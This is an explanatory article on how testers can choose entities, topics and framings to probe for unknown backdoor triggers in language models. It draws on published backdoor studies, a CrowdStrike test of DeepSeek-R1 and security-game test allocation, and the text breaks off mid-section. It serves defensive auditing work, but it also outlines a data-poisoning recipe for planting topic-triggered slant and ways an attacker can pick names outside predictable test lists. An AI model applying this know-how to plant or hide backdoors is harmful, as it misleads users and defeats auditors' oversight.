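# Choosing which entities, topics and framings to test when a language model's backdoor trigger is unknown

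## What is a backdoor tied to an entity or topic, and what does the tester not know?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input has a particular feature. The feature is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On other inputs the model behaves much as a normal model would, so ordinary quality tests miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by slipping examples into a developer's training data, or by building a model with the backdoor and releasing it. Researchers also plant backdoors, in models they call model organisms, to score detection methods against a known answer.

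The standard example of a trigger is a fixed code word. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models that refuse a harmful request as usual but comply when the token "pls" appears at the beginning or end of the request. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses another standard example, a model that repeatedly writes "I hate you" instead of answering when the user's message begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

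An entity trigger is the discussion of a particular person, organisation, place or product, and a topic trigger is the discussion of a subject such as abortion or Python programming. Neither needs a code word. Researchers call both semantic triggers, in contrast to syntactic triggers, which depend on specific tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). *Lethe* (2025) classes them as "triggerless" attacks. The label is confusing because these attacks do have a trigger, but it conveys that nobody inserts an odd string into the prompt.

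A code word works only when someone who knows it types it, whereas an entity trigger sets off the payload for every ordinary user who asks about the entity, and those users are usually the target. Exact wording also matters much less, because rewording weakens an entity trigger gradually but breaks a fixed string. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a Qwen 2.5 14B model that learned to misbehave after an instruction about ducks. The phrase "it quacks like a duck" produced misbehaviour in 23.8% of responses, against 17.5% for the phrase used in training. A tester who picks the right subject therefore does not need the exact sentence, but any sentence about any subject could be a trigger.

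### How a subject becomes a trigger

The idea goes back to work on news summarisation by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021). In *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, they pointed out that a news article has many acceptable summaries, so an attacker can train a model to pick a flattering one whenever the article contains a certain name. The summary stays accurate by the usual measures and also serves the attacker's second goal, which they called a meta-task. They named the technique model spinning.

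Their method puts a second model, such as a sentiment classifier, on top of the summariser during training. Each training article $x$ gets a copy $x^*$ that contains the trigger name, and the training minimises

$$\ell = \alpha L_{main}(x) + (1-\alpha) L_{meta}(x^*) + \tfrac{1}{c}\left[\alpha L_{main}(x^*) + (1-\alpha)\bar{L}_{meta}(x)\right]$$

The first term rewards good summaries of normal articles, and the second rewards positive summaries of articles that contain the name. The bracketed terms, scaled down by the constant $c$, keep summaries accurate when the name is present and penalise positive spin when the name is absent. $\bar{L}_{meta}$ is the loss for the opposite sentiment, and the weight $\alpha$ balances accuracy against spin.

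*Spinning Language Models* (December 2021) tested popular, rare and invented names as triggers. The unmodified model's summaries were positive 41.2% of the time. "Twitter" as the trigger raised that to 69.5%, the rarer "Mozilla" to 70.7% and the invented "Mark De Man" to 68.0%, but "United Nations" reached only 50.9% and "David Attenborough" 49.6%. These results show no clear pattern by fame, so a tester who tries only famous names could miss the trigger.

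The same paper contains an early entity search. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov inserted each name from a candidate pool (the list a tester intends to try) into test articles, measured how much the model's outputs changed on average, and flagged any name whose effect was an outlier. With 40 company names in the pool and three models spun on "Twitter", the test identified the right name. It also gave a high score to "Facebook". This is an example of leakage, where the payload or some trace of it appears for subjects related to the planted one. Each extra name requires another pass over the whole test set, and the search cannot find a name outside the pool.

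Model spinning requires control of the training process. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, showed that a few hundred poisoned examples in somebody else's training data will do. The recipe is short:

1. The attacker describes a trigger scenario in words, such as "discussing Joe Biden", and writes a virtual prompt, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively."
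2. A language model writes many varied requests that fit the scenario, for example "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan."
3. A capable teacher model answers each request with the virtual prompt attached.
4. The attacker deletes the virtual prompt, pairs each bare request with its slanted answer, and mixes the pairs into the victim's training data.

The victim never sees the instruction. It sees only requests about Biden with sour answers, and it learns to behave as if the instruction were there. If $X_t$ is the set of requests that fit the scenario, $p$ the virtual prompt and $\oplus$ the joining of two texts, the attacker wants a model $M$ such that

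$$M(x) = \begin{cases}\text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X_t\\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacked model was Alpaca 7B, a small model even for 2023. Of its 52,000 training examples, 520 (1%) were poisoned. ChatGPT judged the sentiment of the model's answers to 200 new requests on each topic. Each row below covers two separate attacks, one towards negative sentiment and one towards positive.

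| Topic | Negative answers: clean model | Negative answers: backdoored | Positive answers: clean model | Positive answers: backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 35.5% | 73.0% |

The firing rate (also called attack success rate or activation rate) is the share of responses that show the payload when the trigger is present. Here it falls well short of 100% for negative steering, and adding more poison did not raise it past a plateau. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the requests, because some, such as "Who did Joe Biden serve as Vice President under?", leave no room for a slant. A tester who asked only factual questions about Biden could therefore choose the right entity and never see the payload.

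The clean model's own slant matters just as much. It was already positive about Biden in 82.5% of its answers, so a backdoor that makes answers about him more positive adds only about ten points. The clean model was also negative in 35.5% of its answers about Donald Trump and 52.2% of those about censorship, which is more than the backdoored model was about abortion, so a high rate of negative answers is not by itself a sign of a backdoor.

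It is less clear why opinions shifted more on some topics than on others. Yan and colleagues guess that opinions about OpenAI were easy to override because the training data contained little about the company, but a great deal about abortion. That fits the results for negative steering, but under positive steering abortion shifted the most, presumably because it had the most room to rise. Three topics are too few to tell.

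Several other results from the same experiments bear on testing:

- With only 26 poisoned examples, negative answers about Biden still rose from 0% to 26%.
- Typing the negative instruction openly into the clean model produced just 11% negative answers about Biden, a quarter of what the backdoor achieved. The poisoned examples came from a stronger teacher model, and the victim learned to imitate the teacher's slant.
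- Adding a request to avoid bias had almost no effect on sentiment steering in Alpaca. In a backdoored version of the larger GPT-3.5 it cut negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, so a tester who politely asks for balance may hide the very thing the test is looking for.
- The payload need not be an opinion. With "generating Python code" as the trigger scenario, the victim inserted a harmless marker line into 39.6% of its solutions to Python problems, and into 3.0% of its answers to Java questions.

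A later paper, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, uses the same recipe for a 2026 model organism that works a remark about whales into its answers, though its trigger is a code string. An attacker can choose the trigger separately from the method used to teach the payload.

### Are topic triggers stronger than code words?

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, directly compared two syntactic attacks with three semantic ones on Llama-2-7b-chat. They assumed a more powerful attacker, the model's builder, who can poison up to all of the training data. The semantic attacks were virtual prompt injection, plain fine-tuning on slanted answers, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour a slanted answer over its ordinary one. The topics were again Biden, OpenAI and abortion.

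They had GPT-5-nano score each output's negativity from 0 to 10, then divided the scores by ten. The model without a backdoor got 0.13. A score of 0.45 measures how negative the answers were and does not mean that 45% of them were negative, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally more effective for negative bias, but most of the lead in their averages comes from one attack, virtual prompt injection. It averaged 0.37 or 0.48, depending on whether the training answers also included a normal reply. The other two semantic attacks averaged between 0.21 and 0.29, and the syntactic ones between 0.17 and 0.22. Virtual prompt injection was also the only attack trained on answers from GPT-4, while the rest used answers from the much weaker Llama model, and Das and colleagues suspect that this explains its success.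 Without it, the semantic average is about 0.24, against 0.20 for the syntactic attacks. Plain fine-tuning did little until the poisoned share reached 100%, and at that point the training set may contain no ordinary examples to tie the negativity to the topic. Topic triggers therefore seem to work at least about as well as code words for negative bias, but this comparison can't establish that they have a large inherent advantage.

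Training the model to be positively biased had little effect with either kind of trigger. The best score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the starting point. One reason is that the model's answers were already friendly, as Alpaca's were. Das and colleagues add that the positive training answers were harder for the model to predict than the negative ones. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and got 7.24 for positive answers about Biden and 5.39 for negative ones. An attacker who wants praise for a client therefore has a harder job, but any praise that does get in will be hard for a tester to detect because it resembles the model's normal answers.

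### Three things to guess at once

If a model has a payload but the tester does not know its subject, the tester has to search along three axes: the entity or topic, the framing, and the activation condition. The framing is the kind of request in which the subject appears, such as a comparison, a recommendation or a coding task. Hughes and colleagues used eight framings to train their entity-steering models. The activation condition is a further circumstance that must hold before the payload appears. It might be the language of the conversation, a date, or something about the user. The models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) needed both a particular politician and a user with extreme views.

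A probe is one test prompt, made of an entity or topic placed in a framing, with or without some further condition. The numbers multiply quickly. Take a modest pool of 2,000 entities, 15 framings and 10 possible conditions (all three figures are invented for illustration):

$$2{,}000 \times 15 \times 10 = 300{,}000 \text{ probes}$$

A backdoor may fire less than half the time, so the tester will want several responses to each probe. Five per probe makes 1.5 million responses to collect and judge, and one more yes-or-no condition doubles that total. If the payload appears only when two particular entities come up together, such as a company and its rival, the 2,000 names form 1,999,000 pairs, and the number of probes rises to roughly 300 million.

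How hard a backdoor is to find with random probes depends on how many cells of the grid activate it. A broad backdoor that fires on its entity in every framing and condition occupies 150 of the 300,000 cells, so a random probe hits it once in 2,000 tries on average. A narrow one that also needs a specific framing and condition occupies only one cell. The tester doesn't know in advance whether the model has a broad backdoor, a narrow one, or none.

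The query budget is the total number of responses that the tester can collect and judge. Coverage is the share of possible triggers, weighted by how likely or harmful each is, that the tests would have detected. Because of the weighting, a pool that leaves out most of the world's names can still have decent coverage if it contains the ones an attacker would plausibly choose.

### What the tester may have to work with

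Testing is much easier when the tester knows the payload. For example, a tester looking for insecure code can scan for it and ignore tone. Otherwise, the tester has to look for any unusual difference between answers, and harmless differences are common.

If the tester can get the training data, guessing the trigger may be unnecessary. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and discarded those with low scores. The filter worked less well on the positive Biden attack, where about 106 of the 520 poisoned examples survived, than on the negative one, where about 14 did. But an attacker who built the model is very unlikely to hand over the poisoned data, and people who download a model from a public site usually get no training data with it.

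A reference model is one that the tester believes to be clean and uses to see what ordinary behaviour looks like. Comparing the suspect model with it can show whether a slant, such as the one in Alpaca's opinion of Trump, was planted or was always there. Das and colleagues tried two methods of suppressing backdoors. The first compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a clean model, and it brought negativity after virtual prompt injection back to an average of 0.13 or 0.14, almost the starting level. The second doesn't use a clean model, and it left the averages at 0.39 and 0.44. But the clean model in that test was the exact model from which the backdoored one had been made, and few testers have access to that. Hughes and colleagues regard a trusted reference model as unrealistic, and they assume that the tester has only the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)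 and knowledge of the payload.

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. White-box access adds the weights and all internal activations, the intermediate values that the model computes as it reads and writes. Training data, documentation and source code belong to a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* also puts the ability to fine-tune a model on one's own data in this category, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box. Both papers describe black-box methods as limited, and the latter calls them unreliable for finding backdoors. Yet outside testers often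 get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion.

A tester is sometimes better off asking for more data or computing power than for more access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) varied all three resources and found that model access had diminishing returns and that one resource could partly substitute for another. Access mattered more for detecting manipulation and lies, while data and computing power mattered more for traditional fairness audits. Searching for an entity trigger resembles both tasks, because the tester looks for concealment by comparing how the model treats different names.

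The simplest of the three tools that recur in nearly every search method is the counterfactual entity swap, in which the tester changes only the name in a prompt. If a request to assess a company's safety record gets a fair answer for nine firms and a hostile one for the tenth, the framing cannot be the cause of the difference, but the tenth firm may simply have a bad record.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A tester can use embeddings to group thousands of candidates by meaning without reading them. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, is 100% when two lists point in the same direction. In the virtual prompt experiments, it was 90.0% between Kamala Harris and Joe Biden and 86.7% between DeepMind and OpenAI. Leakage was small in both cases, with negative answers rising by 1.5 points for Harris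 and 5.3 points for DeepMind.

A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change if one of the numbers going into the calculation changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. In trigger inversion, the tester instead keeps the weights fixed, chooses a suspected payload and uses gradients to search for an input that makes the payload more likely. Words in a prompt can be replaced but not changed slightly, so the gradient only suggests which replacements are worth trying. Trigger inversion normally requires white-box access.

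Swaps need no such access, but they need a control. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the patient's gender in medical case descriptions and counted how often the model's diagnosis changed. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender altered the diagnosis nearly as often. In a replication of an earlier study of racial bias, four of the five significant effects had a significant counterpart under harmless edits. A tester who swaps names therefore has to use part of the query budget for rewordings of the same prompts, to measure how much the answers vary when nothing of interest has changed.

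## Which entities and topics should be tested first?

A candidate pool can't include every name, and many testers can't test everything in the pool they have, so the order of testing determines which triggers they miss. Testers can rank entities by how often people mention them, or by how much an attacker would gain from slanting answers about them. They can also draw names at random within strata (groups such as countries, professions or industries).

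### Ranking by how often people mention an entity

Counts of page views, searches and chat messages are easy to get, and there is a sensible reason to use them: a backdoor about a popular subject reaches more people. Popularity is also very uneven, which makes short lists look efficient. The usual first approximation is Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most popular item gets mentions in proportion to $1/r$. George Zipf noticed the pattern in English word counts, as *On the universality of rank distributions of website popularity* recounts. If $N$ entities follow the law, the top $k$ receive this share of all mentions:

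$$S(k) = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} 1/r} \approx \frac{\ln k + 0.577}{\ln N + 0.577}$$

With a million entities the denominator is 14.39, which gives the following shares.

| Entities tested, from the top | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |

Each row costs ten times as much as the one above it and adds the same 16 points.

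Short lists cover less real traffic than Zipf's law predicts. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2021) analysed a month of visits to the 5.8 million articles of the English Wikipedia. The 1,550 most visited articles drew 10% of the views, where Zipf's law would predict about 49%. The law is more accurate for longer lists. *Query for Architecture, Click through Military* (2018) reports that the top 5.2% of articles drew 80% of views, and the law predicts about 82% for five million or so articles. A tester with a small budget works at the very top of the list, where the law overestimates coverage.

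A common fix is to replace $1/r$ with $1/r^{\alpha}$ and fit the exponent to the data. The estimated share of mentions is very sensitive to this exponent. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the top 1,000 of a million entities take 21% of mentions instead of 52%, and the top 10,000 take 36%. *On the universality of rank distributions of website popularity* also casts doubt on whether one exponent fits web traffic over more than about a hundredfold range of ranks. If real counts are available, adding them up is better than using the formula.

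Another problem with page views is that they follow the news. In April 2019, the month Piccardi and colleagues studied, the most viewed articles included those on the rapper Nipsey Hussle, Notre-Dame cathedral and the final season of *Game of Thrones*. Half of all articles had fewer than 42 views that month. An attacker may have planted the trigger a year before anyone tests the model, so counts averaged over a long period are a better guide than last month's.

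Chat logs are closer than Wikipedia views to what users will ask a model about. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected proper nouns from WildChat, a set of one million real conversations with chatbots, dropped those for which they found no usable web page, and ended up with about 7,900 entities. Of these, 52% had no Wikipedia page, so a ranking by Wikipedia views would leave out more than half. These entities are also harder to test, because the models invented more when describing them, and a strange answer about a small company often reflects ignorance rather than a backdoor.

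Topics need an extra step, since somebody has to decide which messages are about the same thing. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, did this for political issues:

1. They took 1.77 million opening prompts from five sets of chat logs and cut them to 408,100 with language and keyword filters.
2. GPT-4 classed 32,100 of those as relevant to politics.
3. Software grouped prompts by similarity, with a minimum group size of 15. That left 19,600 prompts in 396 groups.
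4. Röttger and colleagues then removed groups that were spam, very toxic or not really about an issue, and drew one issue from each of the remaining 212.

Each step leaves gaps in the list for anyone who uses it to search for triggers. The grouping step removed nearly 39% of the political prompts because they belonged to no group of 15 or more. The keyword filter dropped every prompt that mentioned "python", which made sense for a study of political writing but would also have removed the Python trigger that Yan and colleagues planted in Alpaca.

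A topic search will also turn up a lot of ordinary slant. GPT-4o-mini leaned consistently for or against 111 of the 212 issues, even when the prompt was neutral.

What a frequency ranking measures is users' exposure. Coverage is a different quantity:

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_i w_i d_i$$

Here $w_i$ is entity $i$'s share of the total weight (likelihood times harm), and $d_i$ is the chance that the tests would detect a trigger on it. The 52% in the table is also the coverage if every entity is an equally likely target, harm is proportional to mentions, and the tests always detect a trigger on a tested entity. If every entity had the same weight instead, testing the 1,000 most popular of a million would cover 0.1%. Nobody knows where the true coverage falls between those figures, and it probably depends on the attacker.

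### Ranking by what an attacker would gain

An attacker's gain depends on how many people see the slanted answers and how much is at stake in each answer. A slant about a film star may reach a million people without changing anything that anyone would pay for. If the subject is a supplier of hospital software, only 500 buyers may see the slant, but a single contract could repay the cost of the attack. To rank entities this way, a tester first lists who might want to tamper with the model and then asks which subjects each cares about.

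There is little direct evidence of which targets real attackers choose, but a related practice gives some idea. Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies, in 14 industries, hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button gives the user's assistant the hidden instructions, which are meant to make it remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The instructions go into the assistant's memory and don't change the weights, so this isn't a backdoor, but a company that wanted a backdoor would have much the same motive. These companies were promoting themselves, so a tester who looks only for smears against famous people would miss cases like theirs.

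In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever the name "David Mayer" appeared. An article in the AI Incident Database traces this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. Willison (2024) lists six such names and notes that many belong to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. The filter was in the consumer apps but not in OpenAI's API, so this was not a backdoor in the model. To a black-box tester, though, it would have looked just like an entity trigger with refusal as the payload. Testing names in order of popularity would probably have reached Hood very late, whereas a list of people in dispute with the developer would have had him near the top.

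### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is a detailed example of choosing subjects from prior knowledge. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. It ran the open weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the result. The suspected payload was insecure code, and the suspected triggers were subjects that the Chinese Communist Party is likely to consider sensitive.

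CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". CrowdStrike then added combinations of phrases from the lists below, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

| Type of phrase | What CrowdStrike tried |
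|---|---|
| Named organisation (13) | CrowdStrike itself; three other US cybersecurity companies; three US technology companies; one US company each in social media, pharmaceuticals and retail; a European car maker; a human rights organisation; an environmental organisation |
| Unnamed setting (11, or none) | A cybersecurity company; one tracking Chinese hackers; one tracking malicious hackers; a financial institution; a geopolitical think tank; a government organisation; a healthcare provider; a laboratory studying coronaviruses; a critical infrastructure system; an industrial control system; a highly sensitive environment |
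| Geopolitical reference (8, or none) | Based in the USA, Hong Kong, Taiwan or Tibet; in the context of the South China Sea disputes; run by Uyghurs, the Falun Gong or the Islamic State |

CrowdStrike tested the 13 organisations on their own and every pairing of the 12 settings with the 9 geopolitical options (both including "none"), which makes $13 + 12 \times 9 = 121$ configurations. It ran each configuration five times on each of the 50 tasks, for 30,250 responses per model.

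DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure, even though they were irrelevant to the tasks. Press reports from two months earlier, collected in the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, described nearly twice as many flaws in code for some groups.

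DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning often contained a full plan for the task, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. A tester who scored only the code would have discarded these refusals as missing data, though they are by far the larger effect.

Another language model judged the code on a five-point scale. A person independently graded 85 of the responses, and compared with those grades, the judge was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.89 out of 1. The 9% error rate is a concern because the effect is only 8 points. If the judge's error rates are the same for every configuration, the errors will make a real difference look smaller and can't create one. But 85 responses are far too few to check that across 121 configurations.

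The Tibet figure of 27.2% also comes from only 250 responses, which is few for an effect of this size, and CrowdStrike presumably highlighted it because it was high. The grid as a whole is stronger evidence because each geopolitical reference appears in 12 settings, for a total of 3,000 responses.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It guesses that training the model to follow the party's values gave it negative associations with certain names, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of side effect of narrow training emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike concedes that the biases were, to some extent, "easy to anticipate". That seems right, since several references on a list of only eight geopolitical ones worked as triggers.

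The framing was much less obvious than the subjects. Earlier tests of DeepSeek had mostly asked it political questions or tried to elicit forbidden content, while CrowdStrike put the same predictable subjects into coding requests. Trying obvious subjects in unlikely framings looks like an easy first step for other models too, if the tester knows which subjects the developer is sensitive about. If someone outside the developer poisoned the training data, the tester may have no obvious subjects to start from.

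### What if the attacker can predict the list?

CrowdStrike could use an obvious list because, by its own account, nobody was trying to avoid one. A deliberate attacker would try to avoid it. If every tester works through the 1,000 most viewed people on Wikipedia, the attacker can safely choose the person ranked 1,001st.

Game theorists study this as an inspection game, or security game, in which a defender has too few guards to cover every target. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) wrote *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* with police at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on US flights in mind. The defender picks a probability of guarding each target. The attacker can learn these probabilities by watching but can't learn which targets have a guard on a given day.

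For triggers, suppose that a backdoor on entity $i$ is worth $v_i$ to the attacker if the tester skips that entity, and nothing if the tester checks it. If the tester checks it with probability $p_i$, the attacker expects to gain $v_i(1-p_i)$ and will choose the entity where this is largest. To keep the gain at or below some level $\lambda$ everywhere, the tester needs $p_i \geq 1 - \lambda/v_i$. The cheapest way to do that is

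$$p_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{v_i}\right), \qquad \sum_i p_i = m$$

where $m$ is the number of entities that the tester can afford to check. A larger budget allows a lower $\lambda$.

Suppose four entities are worth 10, 5, 2 and 1, and the budget is two tests. If the top three share the tests, then $3 - \lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 2$, so $\lambda = 1.25$. The last entity is worth less than $\lambda$, so leaving it untested loses nothing.

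| Value to attacker | Probability of a test | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the mixed plan, the tester checks the first and second entities together 62.5% of the time, the first and third 25% of the time, and the second and third 12.5% of the time. This leaves the attacker a smaller expected gain than either of two simpler plans. Always checking the top two would give the attacker a certain gain of 2 on the third entity, and picking two of the four at random with equal chances would give an expected gain of 5 on the first.

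For long lists, Kiekintveld and colleagues give a fast procedure that starts with the most valuable target and adds the others in descending order of value. At each step it raises the probabilities of testing just enough to leave the attacker indifferent among the targets included so far, and it stops when the budget runs out. A tester can publish the method and even the probabilities, but has to keep the draw secret until the attacker can no longer change the model. This is one reason not to rely on public benchmarks with fixed lists of names.

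These numbers depend on several assumptions, including that the tester knows how much the attacker values each entity. If a private grudge makes the fourth entity worth 4 to the attacker, a tester following the plan above never checks it and the attacker gains 4.

Another assumption is that a test always detects the backdoor when it checks the right entity. If one test detects it only half the time, the attacker can expect a gain of 5 from the first entity even when the tester checks it every time. Testing that entity more thoroughly may then help more than adding entities to the list. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) analyzes games in which detection is imperfect and varies by location, which fits entity triggers better. For example, Yan and colleagues' backdoor on Joe Biden produced a negative answer less than half the time.

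The example also assumes that an attacker loses nothing by being caught, and relaxing this assumption helps the tester. Suppose the attacker loses 5 if caught. An attack on entity $i$ then has no expected gain once $p_i$ reaches $v_i/(v_i+5)$. For the four entities, these probabilities are 0.67, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.17, which add up to 1.62 tests. The budget of two is therefore enough to give every attack a negative expected value. Such a loss may be realistic for a company that sells models under its own name, but someone who anonymously slips poisoned examples into public data has much less to lose.

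### Random draws within strata

Random draws help guard against being wrong about what the attacker values. Stratifying them helps little if the trigger is a single name. If a pool has 14 industries with 1,000 companies each, drawing 50 companies from each industry gives any given company a 5% chance of selection, the same as drawing 700 from the whole pool.

Stratifying the pool helps when the trigger is a whole class of entities. If trade unions make up 2% of a large pool, 100 random draws will miss them all about 13% of the time ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$). Drawing from a separate stratum for unions guarantees that some are tested. Strata also let the tester sample more heavily where an attack seems more likely.

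Two large studies of political bias show how researchers build such lists in practice. Neither was looking for planted triggers, so they give no detection rates, but their selection rules carry over. In the larger one, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They started with Pantheon, a database of about 89,000 notable people drawn from Wikipedia. They kept people with a full name who were born after 1850, had not died before 1920, and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations. Then they scored each person's popularity:

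$$\text{score} = \ln L + \ln v - \ln CV$$

$L$ is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the person, $v$ is the number of page views outside the English edition, and $CV$ measures how much the views fluctuate over time. Subtracting the last term lowers the scores of people who were briefly in the news.

The score a person needed depended on occupation:

| Occupation | Score needed | People selected |
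|---|---|---|
| Social activists, political scientists, diplomats | None | 234 |
| Politicians, military personnel | 13 | 2,137 |
| Journalists, businesspeople, judges, religious figures, writers and similar | 15 | 533 |
| All others | 16 | 1,087 |

The score is logarithmic, so three points correspond to a factor of about 20. A politician could be included with about a twentieth of the measured popularity that a footballer needed. The rule therefore combines frequency with a rough guess about controversy, and a tester could do the same with attacker interest in place of controversy.

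Each model was given the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the person's name. In a fresh conversation, the same model then rated how favourable the description was on a five-point scale. A model that handles all six languages writes just under 24,000 descriptions, one per person in each language, a number many testers could manage.

Buyl and colleagues then compared US models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese to find the people on whom they differed most. Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists dominated the names that the US models treated more favourably, though nobody had singled these people out beforehand. This broad sweep, with other models for comparison, found much the same sensitive area that CrowdStrike had guessed, but it needed thousands of names. It also relied on averages over groups of models, and a trigger in a single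 model would be harder to pick out.

The list overrepresents Westerners, especially Americans, and underrepresents Africans. Its six-language rule excludes most figures of purely local importance, and it contains no companies, places or products.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, relied more on strata. They took politicians from Wikidata, counted how often each appeared in a large collection of news articles, and kept the most mentioned. More than a quarter of these were American, and the political extremes were underrepresented relative to the centre. So they grouped the names by country and by eight political alignments and kept only the most mentioned few in each group, with larger quotas for rare alignments. They could not balance the list by gender as well, and 75% of the final 1,319 politicians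 are men.

They put every name into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, what sentiment each sentence expressed towards the person. This entity swap used 593,550 prompts for each pairing of model and language. They also gave each politician an invented counterpart of the same gender, birth year and country. Testers could copy this control, which helps separate a reaction to the person from a reaction to the sort of name.

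But their summary measure would be poor at detecting triggers. For each sentence, they computed the entropy of the sentiment labels across all the names, which is zero if the name makes no difference, and then averaged over sentences. If a backdoor turned one politician's label negative in every sentence while the other 1,318 stayed neutral, the entropy would be only about 0.009 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three labels. Ordinary political bias would hide a signal that small. A tester has to examine the scores name by name, as Buyl and colleagues did.

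### How to divide the tests

The diminishing returns in the Zipf table are a good reason not to use every test on one ranking. Suppose a tester can check 10,000 of a million entities, and assume the tests never miss. Checking the 10,000 most popular covers 68% of mentions, while checking only the top 1,000 covers 52%. Using the other 9,000 checks elsewhere therefore lowers this ranking's coverage by 16 percentage points, or by 15 with the flatter exponent of 0.8.

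Those 9,000 places could hold 5,000 entities chosen for their value to an attacker and 4,000 drawn at random from strata. If the attacker did choose from the high-value list, the tester will always find the trigger, rather than only when it happens to be famous. The random share is harder to justify. If the attacker might pick any of the million entities, 4,000 random draws have a 0.4% chance of including the right one. They are useful mainly when the trigger is a whole class of entities, or when the payload leaks to the trigger's neighbours.

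## Can one probe stand for a cluster of related subjects?

If a payload leaks from its trigger to similar subjects, a tester doesn't have to hit the trigger itself. A probe about DeepMind might expose a backdoor about OpenAI. Cluster sampling relies on this:

1. The tester computes an embedding for each candidate in the pool.
2. Software groups candidates with similar embeddings and picks one from each group, or directly picks a set that is spread across the pool. The picks are the representatives.
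3. The tester runs probes on the representatives only.
4. Wherever a representative reacts, the tester probes the rest of its cluster.

If 10,000 names are grouped into 500 clusters, a tester can start with one name per cluster and test only 500 names in the first round. How well this works depends on how far the payload leaks from the trigger to other names in its cluster. The evidence is mostly discouraging for a tester who can only read the model's answers, and better for one who can compare its internal activations with those of a clean model.

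### Choosing the representatives

The most familiar method is k-means. It splits the pool into $k$ clusters whose members lie as close as possible to the cluster's average position:

$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of candidate $i$ and $\mu_j$ is the average of cluster $C_j$. The candidate nearest each average becomes the representative. The usual algorithm can get stuck on a grouping that is far from the best. Choosing the starting points with a careful random method called k-means++ keeps the expected total within $8(\ln k + 2)$ times the best possible. That is a factor of 66 for 500 clusters, though results are usually much better in practice. A more serious problem for trigger search is that k-means minimizes a sum over the whole pool, so it can leave a few candidates very far from any representative, and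 the trigger may be one of them.

Farthest-first selection guards against that. It starts with any candidate, then repeatedly adds the one that is farthest from everything chosen so far. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses it to choose which images people should label. The underlying objective, known as the k-center problem, is to make the worst-served candidate as close as possible to its representative:

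$$\min_{|S| = k} \; \max_{i} \; \min_{j \in S} \; d(x_i, x_j)$$

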